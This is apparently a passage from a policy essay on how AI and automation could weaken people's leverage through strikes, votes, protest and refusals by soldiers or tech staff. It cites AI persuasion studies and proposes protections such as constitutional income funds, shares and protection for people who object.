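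Protests also succeed when the people sent to stop them refuse. In February 1986 soldiers in Manila would not attack the crowds demanding that President Ferdinand Marcos leave, and he fled within days. An armed drone ordered to attack would do so unless someone had designed it not to. Von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon, and notes that cheap ones may reach rebels as well as governments. But a ruler doesn't have to replace the whole army, because a few thousand loyal drone operators might be enough to control a capital whose garrison refused to help.

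People usually defend the requirement for human control of weapons as a way to prevent machines from making mistakes. It also preserves people who can refuse to use the weapons, provided that each person controls few enough for a refusal to matter.

AI companies depend on a small number of engineers, who can refuse to do the work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Greg Brockman also withdrew his political donation after staff protests.

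The Altman case shows how much leverage these employees had, but they used it to restore a chief executive, not to slow AI down. Many also own shares that gain value as their company grows. Google promised after the protest not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. If AI learns to do AI research, these engineers could be among the first people whose refusal stops mattering, because automating their work is one of the industry's main goals.

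| Form of resistance | What people withhold | What could replace or defeat it | How far it depends on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | Work | Machines that do the work during a stoppage | Entirely |
| Votes | Office | Cancelled or empty elections; manipulated opinion | Indirectly, through the reasons elites accept elections |
| Courts | Legal force | New laws; officials who ignore rulings | Little, while officials obey |
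| Purchases | Money | Business customers; state contracts | Heavily, unless people have other income |
| Land and permits | Places to build | Other towns; a higher government; existing sites | Little |
| Mass protest | Public order and cooperation | Surveillance; automated policing | Partly, because strikes add to its force |
| Refusal by police and soldiers | Force | Drones and a small loyal staff | Entirely, but on a few people's work |
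| Refusal by AI companies' staff | Expertise | AI that does AI research | Entirely, but on a few people's work |

### Whether public opinion would hold

Votes, permits and protest all depend on what people believe, and AI may become very good at changing those beliefs. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had beaten debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

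An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

These results don't show that a company could talk a whole country into accepting its own displacement. People in experiments agree to talk to a chatbot, while many voters would ignore a political one. Unions and campaigners can also use the same systems. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, even a short pessimistic message made more people want politicians to act. Someone who has just lost a job may also be harder to persuade than someone discussing an issue that doesn't affect them.

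The two sides would not be evenly matched, though. A union would have to rent the AI system it uses to persuade people from an AI company, and that company could change how the system discusses automation for all its users at once. Small changes might be enough to shift public opinion, because many people are undecided or care more about other things. Public opinion is therefore a weak safeguard if the companies that people want to restrain also supply the AI systems that advise them. Requiring developers to disclose how they instruct their systems to discuss political subjects would help. People would have to win that rule while they could still form an opinion without much help from those systems.

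### What to secure while labour still counts

People who expect to lose leverage can use it now to gain powers that will outlast it. The oil states suggest that timing matters. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) uses a formal model to show that leaders who face few limits before their state comes to depend on resource income have little reason to accept new ones afterwards. Norway already had limits on its leaders before it came to depend on oil income.

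Alaska's oil fund shows that the legal form of a protection can matter. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil income into a permanent fund, whose principal legislators can't spend. But the annual dividend that residents have received since 1982 rests on ordinary law. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut, though the fund itself remained intact.

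A guaranteed income from AI would be easy to cut if it depended on a yearly budget. Shares that people owned in their own names would be safer, especially if a constitution protected them, and would give people some leverage as consumers. A right to sue over automated decisions would still be useful when people were no longer needed as workers, as long as their legal fees were covered and the software had to be disclosed. So would a town's power to refuse a building, if the state couldn't easily cancel that power.

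Rules that keep people in positions where they can refuse may be the most urgent. A government is more likely to accept limits on automated policing and weapons while it still needs police officers and soldiers. While AI companies still compete for employees, they are more likely to accept strong protection for those who object or report dangers.

Laws depend on people to enforce them, and a government that didn't need anyone could amend a constitution as well as a budget. But breaking a clear constitutional rule gives judges, officials and rival politicians an obvious moment to object. They would have to act early. A 2021 study cited by von Knebel found that only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide towards autocracy avoided breakdown. It also found that a richer economy made the slide less likely to begin but didn't help to stop it.

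Unions face a difficult choice between money and lasting influence over the company. Their members need money now, and the West Coast dockworkers took mostly money in exchange for their work rules. A union that can still stop 90% of production could accept a smaller raise in return for shares, board seats or a permanent right to approve new systems. If it waits until it can stop only 5%, the company will have little reason to offer either money or influence.
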